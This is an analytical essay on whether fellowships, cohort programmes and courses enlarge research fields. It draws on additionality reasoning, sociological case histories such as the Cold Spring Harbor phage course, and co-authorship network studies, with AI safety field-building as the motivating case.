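# Do Fellowships and Cohort Networks Grow New Research Fields? The Evidence, with AI Safety and Cooperative AI as Cases

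## What it means to grow a research field, and what would count as evidence

Field-building is spending or organising meant to increase the number of people working on a research subject, their skills and their connections to one another. A funder who wants more work on a young subject can fund the work directly, through project grants, or pay to bring people into the field. Funders usually bring people in through fellowships, which give a person money for a limited time to do or learn research, often under a mentor; cohort programmes, which admit people as a group to work alongside one another; and short courses, workshops and conferences. Nobody can tell from the popularity of these programmes whether they enlarge a field or mostly select people who would have joined it anyway.

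The answer now matters a good deal for AI safety, which is research aimed at keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of goals that nobody meant to give them. AI safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study how models work inside and advise governments. They work in AI companies, nonprofits, universities and public institutes.

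A 2026 audit of 17 AI safety talent programmes estimated that such programmes had spent at least $70 million so far and found that none of the 17 had published a comparison group. Other counts are higher because they include more kinds of work. A grantmaker at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that their team gave away over $150 million in 2025, a sum that also covers careers advice, university groups and conferences.

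Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems, and the people and institutions that use them, can reach outcomes that are good for all sides when their interests partly conflict. It draws on game theory, economics and machine learning. The field is so much smaller than AI safety that one funder's programmes could visibly change its size.

### What the programmes provide, and at what level

A stipend gives people time for research. One doctoral student in the Coefficient Giving essay used a grant to begin AI safety research on the side, paused the doctorate to join MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, and then started Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Mentors teach skills and some judgement about which problems are worth working on. Cohorts and conferences help people meet each other. Another person in the essay got a post teaching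 at a machine-learning bootcamp after a conversation at a retreat, with three weeks to learn the material. The post led to an internship, and someone from the internship later offered them a job.

Programmes also give participants a credential. In *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin studied a programme that puts newcomers into project teams with a mentor for a few weeks. Of 20 alumni who answered the question, 14 had listed their camp work on later applications, and the median respondent had interacted with five fellow participants since the camp ended. Only about two dozen of 249 participants answered the survey, and the camp commissioned the study, so these results are suggestive at best. A credential may save an employer weeks of searching, or it may just move its holder ahead of another applicant who would have done the job as well.

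That ambiguity is a reason to separate three levels at which a programme may have an effect: the person's career, the ties between people, and the size and durability of the field. A fellowship helps a career if it leads the fellow to do more or better research, or to get a research job. It strengthens ties if people who would have worked apart write together, read one another's drafts and hire one another. A conference for people already in a field adds nobody to it but may still strengthen the ties within it considerably.

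A field's size is easier to observe than its durability, which is its ability to keep recruiting, publishing and employing people after its first funder leaves. *Evaluating Field-Level Progress Toward Systems Change* (Nothmann, Farnham and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a field that grew much more in size than in durability. The Heising-Simons Foundation, an American philanthropy, spent roughly $107 million between 2011 and 2023 to build up the study and teaching of early mathematics. Papers on the subject in prominent early-childhood journals rose from 50 in the five years before 2012 to 304 from 2018 to 2022. The foundation's evaluators still classed the field as "emerging", the first of three stages, followed by "evolving" and "sustaining".

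Nothmann and colleagues use a framework from their own consultancy, Bridgespan, which tracks a reasonable set of things: the knowledge base, the main actors, a shared agenda, infrastructure and resources. But the six-fold rise in papers happened while the foundation was paying, so it isn't evidence of what would last after the foundation left. Nor does anyone know how many of the 304 papers would have appeared without the money. The consultants are candid that they prefej to discuss a funder's contribution without attributing results to it, but a funder deciding whether to spend another $100 million still needs some view of what caused the growth.

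### Why a success rate is not an effect

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people and jobs without the programme. Nobody can observe it, so researchers have to estimate it from other people, places or years. Governments have long faced the same problem in regional policy, and English Partnerships, then England's regeneration agency, set out a standard procedure in its *Additionality Guide* (2008). In one of the guide's examples, employment in an area rises from 8,000 jobs to 20,000 during a development programme. If it would have reached 15,000 anyway, the programme's effect is 5,000 jobs, and the other 7,000 are what the agency calls deadweight. AI safety plainly has some deadweight, since the progress of AI itself draws people to the subject, but it is hard to determine how much.

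A selection effect is a difference in outcomes that comes from whom a programme admits rather than from what it does for them. A fellowship that chooses the most able and motivated applicants will have impressive alumni even if it gives them little more than a room to work in.

Asking people what influenced them does not solve this problem. In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four greatest influences on their careers, and 60% listed at least one programme or organisation that its capacity-building team was funding. This is good evidence that many people in the field passed through these programmes and valued them, but weaker evidence that they would otherwise be doing something else. Someone who read a book, joined a student group and then took a fellowship might have entered the field with only two of the three.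 Such a sample also mostly leaves out people who took a fellowship and then went into another career.

Displacement occurs when a gain for one person or project is offset because another loses the place, or because the winner would have found other support. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) examines the effects of Soviet mathematicians' arrival in the United States after 1992. The newcomers published, but the total output of the mathematicians already there fell, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the two groups' combined output had grown greatly. According to NBER's summary of the study, more mathematicians were competing for a relatively fixed number of research jobs, and Americans became much more likely to change institution, sometimes for a lower-quality one. An evaluation that tracked only the émigrés'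 careers would have recorded a success and missed the losses among American mathematicians.

The cleanest demonstration comes from outside research. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) ran an experiment on job-placement help for young, educated job seekers in 235 French labour markets. They randomly set the share of job seekers in each market who would get the help (none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all), then randomly chose the individuals, so they could see how people without help fared where many of their rivals had it. After eight months, people in the programme were more likely to have a stable job, but the net benefit was very small. The gain did not last, and it seems to have come partly at the expense of those left out, especially where jobs were scarce.

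Displacement also distorts comparisons between fellows and non-fellows. Suppose 20 equally good applicants compete for ten research jobs, and a fellowship accepts ten of the applicants. Without the fellowship, five people from each group would find work. With it, eight fellows and two non-fellows do. An evaluator who compares the groups finds a gap of six jobs, but the field employs ten researchers either way. So a study can fully account for selection and still overstate what the field gained.

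### A test for a placement

Programmes call it a placement when an alumnus takes a research job. A placement adds a researcher to the field only if the alumnus would not otherwise have entered it and the job would not otherwise have gone to someone equally good.

In a hypothetical programme with 100 placements, 30% of the people would not have entered the field without it, and 40% of the jobs would not otherwise have been filled as well. If the two are independent, the programme produced 100 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 12 net additions. Another 18 people entered the field because of the programme but took jobs that equally good candidates would have filled. Another 28 took jobs that were hard to fill but would have entered the field anyway. The remaining 42 would have entered anyway and took jobs that equally good candidates would have filled. If the programme cost $3 million, it spent $30,000 per placement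 and $250,000 per net addition.

Because the shares multiply, a low value of either one holds the result down however high the other goes.

| People who would not otherwise have entered | Jobs that would not otherwise have gone to someone equally good | Net additions per 100 placements |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 12 |
| 60% | 40% | 24 |
| 30% | 80% | 24 |
| 60% | 80% | 48 |
| 10% | 40% | 4 |
| 60% | 5% | 3 |

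The assumption of independence is convenient but may well be false. With shares of 30% and 40%, the true number could be anywhere from 0 to 30, depending on how many of the people who needed the programme took the hard-to-fill jobs. A programme that recruits experienced managers or security engineers from other industries may bring in people who had never considered the field and are hard for it to find, which would raise the number. But if the hardest people to replace are brilliant young researchers who have been reading about AI risk since school, they would probably have joined the field without the programme, which would lower the number.

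At least one study has estimated how many people changed course because of a program. Holton and Yagudin followed 101 participants from three rounds of AI Safety Camp and found that 21 published on AI or AI safety for the first time afterwards. After excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, they judged that eight had plausibly changed course because of the camp, and they gave a range of 5–10% of participants. Those eight are 8% of everyone who attended and 38% of those who began to publish, and the second figure is closer to what belongs in the table. Holton and Yagudin give no estimate for jobs, but they caution that more researchers will not advance the field if it is short of funding.

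An equally good replacement is not always available. The careers charity 80,000 Hours used to emphasise "replaceability", the idea that a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations saves fewer than 100 lives, since another surgeon would have done many of them. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it withdrew the strong version of this idea and apologised for discouraging people from useful jobs. If the preferred candidate for a skilled post declines, the employer may leave it empty or have to hire someone much worse. If the preferred candidate accepts, the runner-up can do something useful elsewhere.

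Jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty count in full, while hiring a better candidate adds only the difference in productivity. If six of the 12 jobs would have stayed empty and six would have gone to someone 80% as productive, the field gains the equivalent of 7.2 researchers, not 12. Runners-up can raise the total. If six of the 18 candidates who lost out to true newcomers go on to fill posts in the field that would otherwise have stood empty, the 12 becomes 18. The result also depends on where one draws the boundary, because displacement generally rises with the area under study, as English Partnerships noted of towns and regions. A researcher's move between two AI safety nonprofits benefits the new employer but not the field, and a move from climate modelling to AI safety benefits AI safety at the expense of climate modelling.

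### Speed

Many alumni say that a programme brought them into the field sooner. One grantmaker in the Coefficient Giving essay credits a career grant and a fellowship with a much faster start, but thinks they would probably have entered the field anyway. Earlier entry is a real benefit, and the *Additionality Guide* treats it as a kind of additional impact. But someone who enters a year early adds one year of work to the field and should not be counted as an additional researcher.

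Adding people to a field gains much more working time than bringing people in sooner. If a research career lasts 20 years, the 12 net additions above are worth 240 working years. If the 70 people who would have come anyway all arrived a year sooner, and 40% of their jobs would otherwise have been left empty or filled by weaker candidates that year, the gain is 28 working years, or 1.4 careers. If only the next five years of AI safety work count, the 12 additions are worth 60 working years against the same 28, and speed becomes a reasonable part of the case for a programme. A programme that makes this argument should measure time to first job, and should not also count its early arrivals as additional people.

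### What the kinds of evidence can show

Sociologists of research specialties can describe what a young field needs, but they do not measure what a programme adds. Co-authorship data can show when scattered authors joined into one network, but not why. Historical cases are the best source on whether fields last, though outside events make it hard to isolate a programme's effect. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, concluded from one fairly thorough study and several quick ones that workshops, fellowships and similar efforts often work, and that fields differ hugely in how much of their growth came from deliberate effort. Comparisons of applicants just above and just below a cutoff, including regression discontinuity designs, address selection bias, but only for borderline applicants. Randomised trials address it best but seldom run long enough to observe a field's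 growth. Studies of funding directed at a topic can show researchers moving towards it, but less easily what work they left to do so. Alumni surveys cover the AI safety programmes themselves, but rely largely on participants' guesses about what they would have done otherwise.

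## Sociological accounts of how research specialties form

A research specialty is a group, smaller than a discipline, whose members share problems and methods, read one another's work, train one another, and recruit successors. Since the 1960s, sociologists have tried to explain how a few scattered people become such a group. They have worked mostly from case histories, which show in some detail what people in young fields did for each other. The most useful case involves a summer course much like a modern cohort programme.

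### Invisible colleges

Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science, argued in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that science had grown too large for anyone to follow by reading. He wrote that active researchers coped by forming informal groups of up to about a hundred people, which he called invisible colleges. Members sent one another drafts long before publication and met at a circuit of institutions, research centres and summer schools, so that within a few years nearly all the important researchers had worked with one another. Price also wrote that members were loyal to the group rather than to the institution that supported them (quoted in Harvey, *Social Research Glossary*, 2012).

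Price did some field-building himself. The sociologist Diana Crane recalls in *How Scientists Communicate* (1989) that he invited several researchers, including her, to a small conference in his office at Yale. They were beginning to study whether scientists in a research area formed social groups or simply read each other's papers.

Crane studied 102 authors in mathematics and 221 in rural sociology, combining publication records with questionnaires about whom they knew and worked with. In a 1969 paper, Crane proposed two signs that a research area is socially organised: its authors have more ties with one another than with outsiders, and some of them take part in its social life much more than others do. Crane found the second sign but not the first, as respondents named people outside the area as often as people inside it. A tie to even one of the highly productive scientists linked a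 less productive colleague to a large network of influence and communication. One well-connected mentor may therefore help a newcomer more than a dozen peers would. But productive people also attract contacts because they are productive, and a one-time questionnaire cannot show whether ties raise productivity or result from it.

Crane also argued that personal contact makes fields grow. If each of a field's N members draws in r newcomers a year, the field gains rN people a year and grows exponentially. As good problems or likely recruits run short, the yearly gain falls to rN(1 − N/K), where K is the size at which growth stops, and the field's size follows an S-shaped logistic curve. If newcomers instead arrive independently and at a steady rate, perhaps after reading a paper, the field grows linearly. Crane held that areas with few personal ties between researchers grow this way.

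The difference is small at first but large in the long run. Suppose a field starts with 20 people. If every five members bring in one newcomer a year, it has about 35 people after three years and 124 after ten. If four people a year join on their own instead, it has 32 after three years and 60 after ten. A funder with three years of data could not tell which kind of field it was supporting.

Crane's own data did not clearly support the logistic growth that her model predicts. *Beyond Invisible Colleges* (Chubin, 1985) quotes a review by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom of *Invisible Colleges* (1972), the book in which Crane set out the model. Hagstrom complained that linear or exponential curves fitted most of the graphs just as well as logistic ones. An exciting discovery could also draw in more people each year, even if none of them met. Crane later described the model as "in a sense, highly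 speculative", a theory of change over time built on studies done at a single point in time. The evidence is fairly good that researchers in an area have informal ties and that these run through a few productive people, but the claim that the ties produce the growth is a reasonable guess.

### Mullins's four stages

Nicholas Mullins, another of Price's guests at Yale, studied the phage group, a circle of biologists who worked on viruses that infect bacteria. *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972) traces the group from a few individuals to the discipline of molecular biology. It divides this history into four stages, according to who talked to whom, who wrote together, who trained whom and who shared a laboratory. In a later book, Mullins applied the same stages to schools of American sociology.

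| Stage | Ties between researchers | Training | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Few; people work on the problem alongside other commitments | No groups of students | No centre |
| Network | Pairs and threes in regular contact, with changing membership | Members start to recruit one another and take on students | Still scattered |
| Cluster | A self-aware group, often with a name, whose members write together | Students gather around key figures | One or a few institutions |
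| Specialty | More impersonal; members know some of each other's work | Regular training and recruitment into posts that belong to the specialty | Many institutions |

A group moves from the normal stage to the network stage when like-minded researchers gather around a particular piece of work. It needs a research success to develop further, and late in the network stage its members usually write down a programme of what they mean to study and how. The next stage, a cluster, typically has at least three researchers with doctorates, plus graduate students, in one place. It also needs leadership, a supportive institution, substantial problems and some luck. Clusters are fragile because they depend on particular people who may leave. A specialty is more durable because it has jobs designated for it, which have to be refilled when the first holders leave.

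The cluster then breaks up because its students become successful in their own right and one institution cannot hold them all. Mullins thought that members lost community spirit as a result. So if a programme's alumni have scattered and seldom see each other, the programme may have failed or may be in the last stage of success. Knowing whether the alumni have students of their own would help an evaluator tell which.

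According to Mullins, most groups never get that far. He listed money among the conditions for success but, as Harvey complains, did not examine how it reaches some scientists and not others. Money is the one condition a funder controls, so this gap limits the practical advice anyone can draw from the stages.

### The phage group and its summer course

The phage group formed around Max Delbrück, a physicist who had become interested in heredity. He visited a leading fruit-fly laboratory in 1937 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology*, decided that even the fly was too complicated for studying how living things reproduce. He chose bacteriophages, or phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A single phage can produce about 200 more in half an hour. In the early 1940s, Delbrück and Salvador Luria began to gather other researchers around this work.

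At first, phage researchers could not compare results, because most of them used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves. In 1944 Delbrück negotiated what became known as the phage treaty, under which the group would concentrate on seven phages and a single strain of bacterium. The National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993), part of a memoir of Delbrück, describes the treaty as an important technical decision. The treaty cost almost nothing, though it needed a negotiator the others would listen to, and it probably did as much for the field as many fellowships would have.

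Delbrück started the course in 1945 at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island where he and his colleagues spent their summers. It ran every year for 26 years, and he was the main instructor for the first three. The first applicants had to pass a test on multiplying and dividing large numbers and some calculus. The students, who learned by doing experiments, ranged from young postdoctoral researchers to the eminent physicist Leo Szilard, who attended in 1947. Maloy (2024), in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, credits this course and its successors with spreading new methods to laboratories around the world, partly through their manuals.

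Well over 400 people took the course. Of the 130 or so who attended in its first ten years, at least 30, or about 23%, became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. That is a good rate for a summer course, but it doesn't show how much the course contributed, because the organisers picked people who were able and already curious. The National Academy of Sciences memoir concludes only that the students' initial interest "must at least have been confirmed". In its annual report, *CSHL AR 1968* (1968), Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory said it believed that many distinguished investigators had learned there "what was important to do", and in the next sentence it stressed the need to choose bright students.

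One student's story shows how hard it is to know what recruits would have done without the phage course. Lark (2015) recalled having an education but no focus. Szilard advised him to spend the summer on either the phage course or a course taught by the microbiologist C. B. van Niel at Pacific Grove in California. Lark wrote to Cold Spring Harbor asking for work to cover the tuition. There were no jobs, but the director passed the letter on to Mark Adams, who by then organised the course, and Adams accepted him. Without the phage course, Lark would apparently have spent the summer learning about microbes in California. But Szilard had taken the phage course himself, so some of its effect on recruitment came through its former students.

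Even a modest effect would have mattered at the start. The first of Delbrück's phage meetings, in 1947, attracted eight people. If only ten of the 30 phage workers and bacterial geneticists entered the field because of the course, it still made a small field much larger. Ten more people would make little difference to a field of thousands, so a programme that admits the same number each year will probably deserve a smaller share of the credit as its field grows.

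The field did become large. In 1953, 272 scientists came to a symposium on viruses at Cold Spring Harbor (Cobb, 2013). Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory guessed in *CSHL AR 1969* (1969) that slightly over 2,500 people worldwide were doing sensible work in molecular biology, and it expected universities to add courses and perhaps departments. The course's 400 or so students would make up about 16% of that number if all had stayed in the field. Most molecular biologists must therefore have entered by other routes, though some no doubt had teachers who had taken the course. The double helix was discovered in the same period, and American government funding for biomedical research grew rapidly, either of which could have filled laboratories without the summer course.

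The group offered more than the course. Students could come back for the phage meetings, which moved to Cold Spring Harbor in 1950 and continued there every year until 1981. They could also train for longer in Delbrück's group at the California Institute of Technology. According to Edgar and Wood, many of the leading molecular biologists passed through it as graduate students or postdoctoral fellows. There were some jobs too. Alfred Hershey, one of the first phage workers, joined the Carnegie Institution's genetics department at Cold Spring Harbor in 1950. A funder who copied only the course would be copying the cheapest part and leaving out the meetings, the graduate places and the jobs.

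Mullins built his stages from this history, so the good fit between the two does not count as a test of his theory.

### Leaders

In a 1972 article in *Science*, "Coherent Social Groups in Scientific Change", Mullins and the psychologist Belver Griffith compared the phage workers with several other tightly knit groups. Each group had acknowledged leaders, a geographical centre and a fairly short period of intense activity. They distinguished intellectual from organisational leadership, though the same person may provide both. An intellectual leader supplies the ideas and decides which problems are worth attacking, while an organisational leader finds money and posts, arranges meetings and makes sure that students have somewhere to go.

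Delbrück did much of both the thinking and the organising in the early years, but others helped with the organising. Milislav Demerec, the director of Cold Spring Harbor, gave up his own research on fruit flies to work on bacteria and phages, and made the course possible. Adams later took over the teaching. This division of labour mattered because in the early 1950s Delbrück became more interested in how a fungus responds to light. A young field is in a weaker position if its only organiser is also its best thinker. The phage course and meetings carried on for decades. By the mid-1970s new techniques such as cloning had changed the subject, and the course became one in advanced bacterial genetics. Its teachers and alumni were still holding reunions when Johnston reported on its anniversary in *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course*.

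Fellowships do not create leaders of either kind, at least not quickly. A programme has to find senior people who are willing to supervise, and supervising takes time. If they would otherwise have spent that time on the field's best research, the field loses some of that research, and the programme's budget does not include this loss.

The most recent book on groups of this kind is Parker's *Island Time* (2025), which covers "theory groups" and the social production of scientific knowledge.

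### Careers

In *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, Ben-David and Collins (1966) argued that a group with ideas, leaders and students may still fail to become a discipline if nobody can make a living in it. They studied psychology, comparing Germany, France, Britain and the United States. Scholars in several countries had thought about an experimental science of the mind well before one existed, but the ideas first led to lasting growth in Germany, in the late nineteenth century. Ben-David and Collins attributed this to the academic job market.

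German physiology had high standing and had grown quickly, but most of its professorships were taken. Philosophy had more openings and less scientific prestige. Wilhelm Wundt, who had trained in medicine and worked in physiology, moved to a chair in philosophy and brought experimental methods with him. This let him keep the standing of a scientist in a field with more room. Ben-David and Collins called the process role-hybridisation, in which someone brings the methods of an old job to a new one and creates a new occupation. Students could then set out to become psychologists. People in Britain and France had similar ideas, but they had less to gain from such a move and trained fewer successors. Americans who had studied in Germany took the new occupation home to expanding universities.

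This account covers only four countries, and the historian Dorothy Ross challenged it the following year, so it is limited evidence. Unlike Price and Crane, it offers an explanation of why ideas may exist for decades before a field forms. It also implies that sensible fellows with other options will leave if there is no post at the end of the fellowship, however good the mentoring was. Money for a few permanent positions might therefore recruit more people than the same money spent on stipends, including people who never applied for any programme.

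Wundt left a crowded field for one with more room. If others move for the same reason, able people with poor prospects in a neighbouring field should be easier to recruit than people who are doing well there, and their old field loses less when they leave.

### New fields as movements

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, brought most of these elements together. They treat a new field or school of thought as something like a social movement, in which people work collectively to pursue a programme that other scholars resist. Its members want scarce posts, money and attention, so its success may leave less for neighbouring fields. They offer four propositions about the conditions under which such movements arise and succeed, and a fellowship can help meet some of these conditions much more than others.

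They first propose that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are unhappy with the dominant ideas in their field. Senior scholars can criticise those ideas at less risk than junior ones, who need jobs and references from the people they would be criticising. One of the examples is ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday life, which grew out of Harold Garfinkel's opposition to Talcott Parsons, the leading sociologist of the day. A fellowship cannot make an eminent professor dissatisfied, but it can send students to one who already is.

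The second proposition is about resources such as research money, jobs, places to publish and prestige. A fellowship provides temporary funding and perhaps some prestige. But Frickel and Gross hold that a movement's members eventually need secure academic posts, which is similar to Ben-David and Collins's point about careers.

The third condition is recruitment. A movement does better the more access it has to places where its members can have sustained contact with potential recruits. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* lists laboratories, conferences, research retreats and academic departments as examples. Fellowships and cohorts meet this condition more directly than the others, and it matters that the contact is sustained. A doctoral student sees a supervisor for years, while someone at a weekend retreat may never hear again from the people they meet.

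Finally, members have to present their ideas in a way that addresses the concerns of people in existing fields. Delbrück's course seems to have done this well for physicists, who found a quantitative biology that required calculus. A programme can improve its chances by choosing mentors who know how researchers in neighbouring fields think. It may reduce them if everyone in the cohort already agrees and nobody has to explain the subject to an outsider.

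All four of Frickel and Gross's propositions are plausible, though perhaps too easy to agree with. They describe what makes success more likely but not by how much, so a funder cannot use them to choose between ten fellowships and one professorship. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* raises a related objection, that the theory identifies favourable conditions but does little to explain how they produce results in particular cases.

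### How far the case histories can be trusted

Chubin collected 324 items on research specialties published between 1972 and 1981, and urged readers not to look for generalisations in them. Researchers disagreed about what they were studying. Chubin counted more than a dozen names for it, including social circle, cluster, network, problem area, coherent group and school of thought, and their meanings often varied between authors.

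A specialty also has no natural boundary, so whoever studies it must decide which papers and people belong. Critics of Crane pointed out that this choice affects the growth curve, which may therefore reflect the counting method more than the field. Counts of AI safety papers have the same problem, because a broader definition of safety can make slow growth look fast even when no new researchers have joined. In Chubin's bibliography, the literature on invisible colleges grew in roughly a straight line, with a bump in 1979, rather than along the logistic curve that Crane had proposed for fields in general.

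A more serious problem is that sociologists mostly chose groups that had succeeded. Harvey notes that Mullins supported the generality of his model with only a few unsystematic illustrations. Suppose that nine in ten young research areas have a charismatic leader and a summer school, and that one in ten areas becomes a specialty whether or not it has them. Nine in ten of the successes will then have had both, and a historian who studies only successes could mistake them for the cause, even though they were just as common among the failures. Frickel and Gross improved on this by including failed movements, but they picked those cases to illustrate their arguments, so their sample can't be used to calculate a success rate.

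Specialties are also hard to study because sociologists usually notice them only once they have become prominent. Chubin quotes the sociologist David Edge's suspicion that a specialty's best work may already be done at that point. By then, participants have had years to settle on a story about how it began. Founders and famous courses are easy to remember, but people who attended a course once and returned to their previous field leave few traces.

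Chubin mentions, almost in passing, that these studies had largely left out the cohorts who trained at a particular time in a particular field. For the question of fellowships, this is the most damaging gap. Sociologists traced the careers of leaders and the links between established researchers. They seldom followed everyone who entered a course in a given year to see where they ended up, let alone compared them with the people the course turned away.

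In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), Frickel described his theory as something like a recipe for changing a field, but one "still under development". He said other scholars had added to it more than they had challenged it. He thought case studies would remain essential, but that by design they do not produce generalisable knowledge. He wanted explicit comparisons between disciplines, countries and periods, but had not yet worked out how to collect the data.

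### What the theories predict

Sociologists disagree about a good deal, but their accounts make predictions that other evidence could contradict. One claim is that jobs matter as much as recruits. If a field is short only of recruits, doubling fellowships should nearly double the number of extra people still working in it five years later. If it is short of jobs, many of the additional fellows will leave, or will stay and displace someone else. Fellows of equal ability should also be more likely to stay in years when employers are hiring.

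If leaders matter as much as Griffith and Mullins thought, two programmes with similar students and budgets should get different results when one has senior researchers who keep supervising its alumni and finding them posts, and the other has only a good curriculum. The gap should widen once the funder stops paying. If it doesn't, either leaders matter less than Griffith and Mullins thought or someone else has taken over their work.

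The prediction about contact is the easiest to check. A single workshop should lead to few lasting collaborations, while people who meet every year, share a laboratory or train under the same supervisor should write together and take on students. At first they would write only in groups of two or three. If Mullins was right, these groups should later merge into larger ones, and co-authorship records should show when.

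## Co-authorship data on when a field has formed

If small groups of researchers merge as a specialty forms, as Mullins thought, the merger should show up in who writes papers with whom. In a co-authorship network, each author is a point, and a line joins any two authors who have written a paper together. If Ana has published with Ben, and Ben with Carla, all three belong to one cluster even if Ana and Carla have never met. A young field consists mostly of small clusters, often one per research group. In an older field, most authors usually belong to a single large cluster, called the giant component. *Who is the best connected scientist?* reports that it holds around 80% or 90% of authors in most of the databases examined. *Linking Behavior in the PER Coauthorship Network* (2016), a study of physics education research, lists shares for established fields from 57% in computer science to 93%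 in biomedicine.

### When the clusters join

Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, traced how the giant component appeared in nine fields, from theories of the early universe to research on bird flu. For each field they counted the authors who had published so far, N, and the co-authorship links among them, E. The two rose together according to a simple rule:

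E = E_i N^α

Here E_i and α are constants that differ between fields. Each link has an author at both ends, so the average number of links per author is

k = 2E/N = 2E_i N^(α−1)

If α is 1, k stays the same as the field grows. If α is greater than 1, the average author has more co-authors as the field grows, which Bettencourt and Kaiser call densification. Small differences in α have large effects. At nanotechnology's α of 1.36, k doubles when the number of authors grows about sevenfold. At bird flu's 1.05, the number of authors would have to grow about a millionfold for k to double.

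At first the new links mostly enlarge separate clusters. At some critical size, N_c, the clusters begin to merge into one. Bettencourt and Kaiser found this point by measuring how much the clusters varied in size, leaving out the largest. The variation peaks while several big clusters coexist and drops once the largest has absorbed the others.

Nanotechnology reached its critical size at 1,460 authors. With E_i = 0.07 and α = 1.36, the rule gives 0.07 × 1,460^1.36, or about 1,408 links, so k is 2 × 1,408 / 1,460, or about 1.93. The actual k at that size was 3.72. The rule fits nanotechnology's whole history very closely, but it tends to undercount links while a network is small, which is when a funder would most like a forecast.

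| Field | Authors in the data | α | Critical size, N_c | Measured links per author at N_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmic inflation | 3,410 | 1.38 | 114 | 1.65 |
| Quantum computing | 7,518 | 1.22 | 171 | 2.85 |
| String theory | 25,022 | 1.36 | 915 | 2.00 |
| Nanotechnology | 333,990 | 1.36 | 1,460 | 3.72 |
| Sustainability science | 36,984 | 1.27 | 6,285 | 3.05 |

Critical size varies widely between fields. Research on inflation, the theory that the universe expanded extremely fast in its first moments, began to join up at 114 authors and quantum computing at 171, but sustainability science did so only at 6,285. Inflation theorists have similar training and can easily work together, while sustainability science draws on many specialties, which may be why its groups stayed apart until the field was much larger. A field of 500 people could therefore be well past its critical size or far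 below it, so a funder has no good way to choose a target headcount.

The critical size also marks only the start of the merger. At that size, according to the formula Bettencourt and Kaiser fitted across the nine fields, the largest cluster would have held about 14% of authors in inflation and 2% in sustainability science.

### The cold fusion contrast

In 1989 two chemists in Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, but other laboratories failed to reproduce it reliably. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, found 871 papers on cold fusion by 1,637 authors. The exponent α was 0.99 ± 0.02, so the field did not densify, and no giant component formed. Cold fusion had 14 times as many authors as cosmological inflation had at its critical size, but they mostly worked in small, separate efforts and had no agreed result to build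 on.

The contrast is striking, but it rests on one failed field. Bettencourt and Kaiser concluded only that densification seemed necessary for a successful field and might not be sufficient. Even that may be too strong. *Scale-free identity* (2024), a study of research on social networks, found that economic sociology, social network analysis and web science all densified without forming a giant component, yet social network analysis has not failed as a field. Mathematics is also more fragmented than physics or neuroscience, according to *Evolution of the social network of scientific collaborations*. A missing giant component may just mean that people in a field prefer to work alone or in small teams.

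### A test on 50 topics

Nine hand-picked fields are a small sample, so Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, tried to find a larger one automatically. They sorted 189,000 condensed matter physics articles from an online archive into 50 topics, using a program that groups documents by the words they share. They gave the program no information about authors.

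In 22 topics, scattered groups in the co-authorship network joined into a loose, treelike cluster, which became dense as later links connected distant branches. Another 17 topics had reached only the treelike stage, and nine showed little or no sign of a giant component. Random collections of articles behaved quite differently, so the pattern does not result merely from combining thousands of papers. When Citron and Way repeated the analysis on 660,000 articles from a database with better coverage of experimental work, ten experimental topics that had looked fragmented also formed large giant components.

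The pattern is therefore common, which makes Bettencourt and Kaiser's result more believable. But all 50 topics came from one branch of physics, and at least one was a collection of review articles rather than a field. Citron and Way also warn that a field without a dense giant component may still be well established.

In their most useful test for a funder, Citron and Way deleted links between co-authors who had not written together again within two, five or ten years. Most studies keep these links permanently. With the shorter limits, some giant components formed much later, and some never formed or began to break up. The one in quantum computing barely changed under the five-year limit, because its members kept writing together.

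Lee, Goh and colleagues (2010), in *Complete trails of co-authorship network evolution*, used a similar method with a two-year limit, chosen to match the length of a typical postdoctoral contract. In the study of complex networks, then a young field, the giant component of active ties held steady at around 10% of all authors. In two fading areas of physics it had shrunk to below 1%, but new authors were still arriving, so counting only newcomers would have made those areas look healthy.

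### Cliques and the ties between them

Members of a cohort write with one another and with their mentor, so they form what network researchers call a clique, a group in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Suppose 100 teams of four people each write one joint paper. Each team has six links, so the field has 600 links and 400 authors, each with three links. That is more links per author than string theory had at its critical size, but the field is still split into 100 unconnected groups. If one person in each team then writes with one person in the next, 99 more links connect all 400 people.

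A funder could thus pay for teams for years, and see the average number of co-authors rise, without connecting the field. A few well-placed ties could do more to connect it. According to Bettencourt and Kaiser, real fields near their critical size look much like this example, with dense cliques arranged in a line and only weak links from each to the next.

Lee and colleagues studied 5,008 papers on complex networks from 1998 to 2008 and found that only 2.8% of new co-authorship links joined two separate clusters of researchers. Yet these links produced the big mergers. In late 2003, the largest cluster absorbed another sizeable one through a single paper with four authors. Most people wrote with colleagues who were already close to them in the network. About 47% of new links between established authors connected people who already had a co-author in common, compared with 1.5% if they had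 chosen partners at random.

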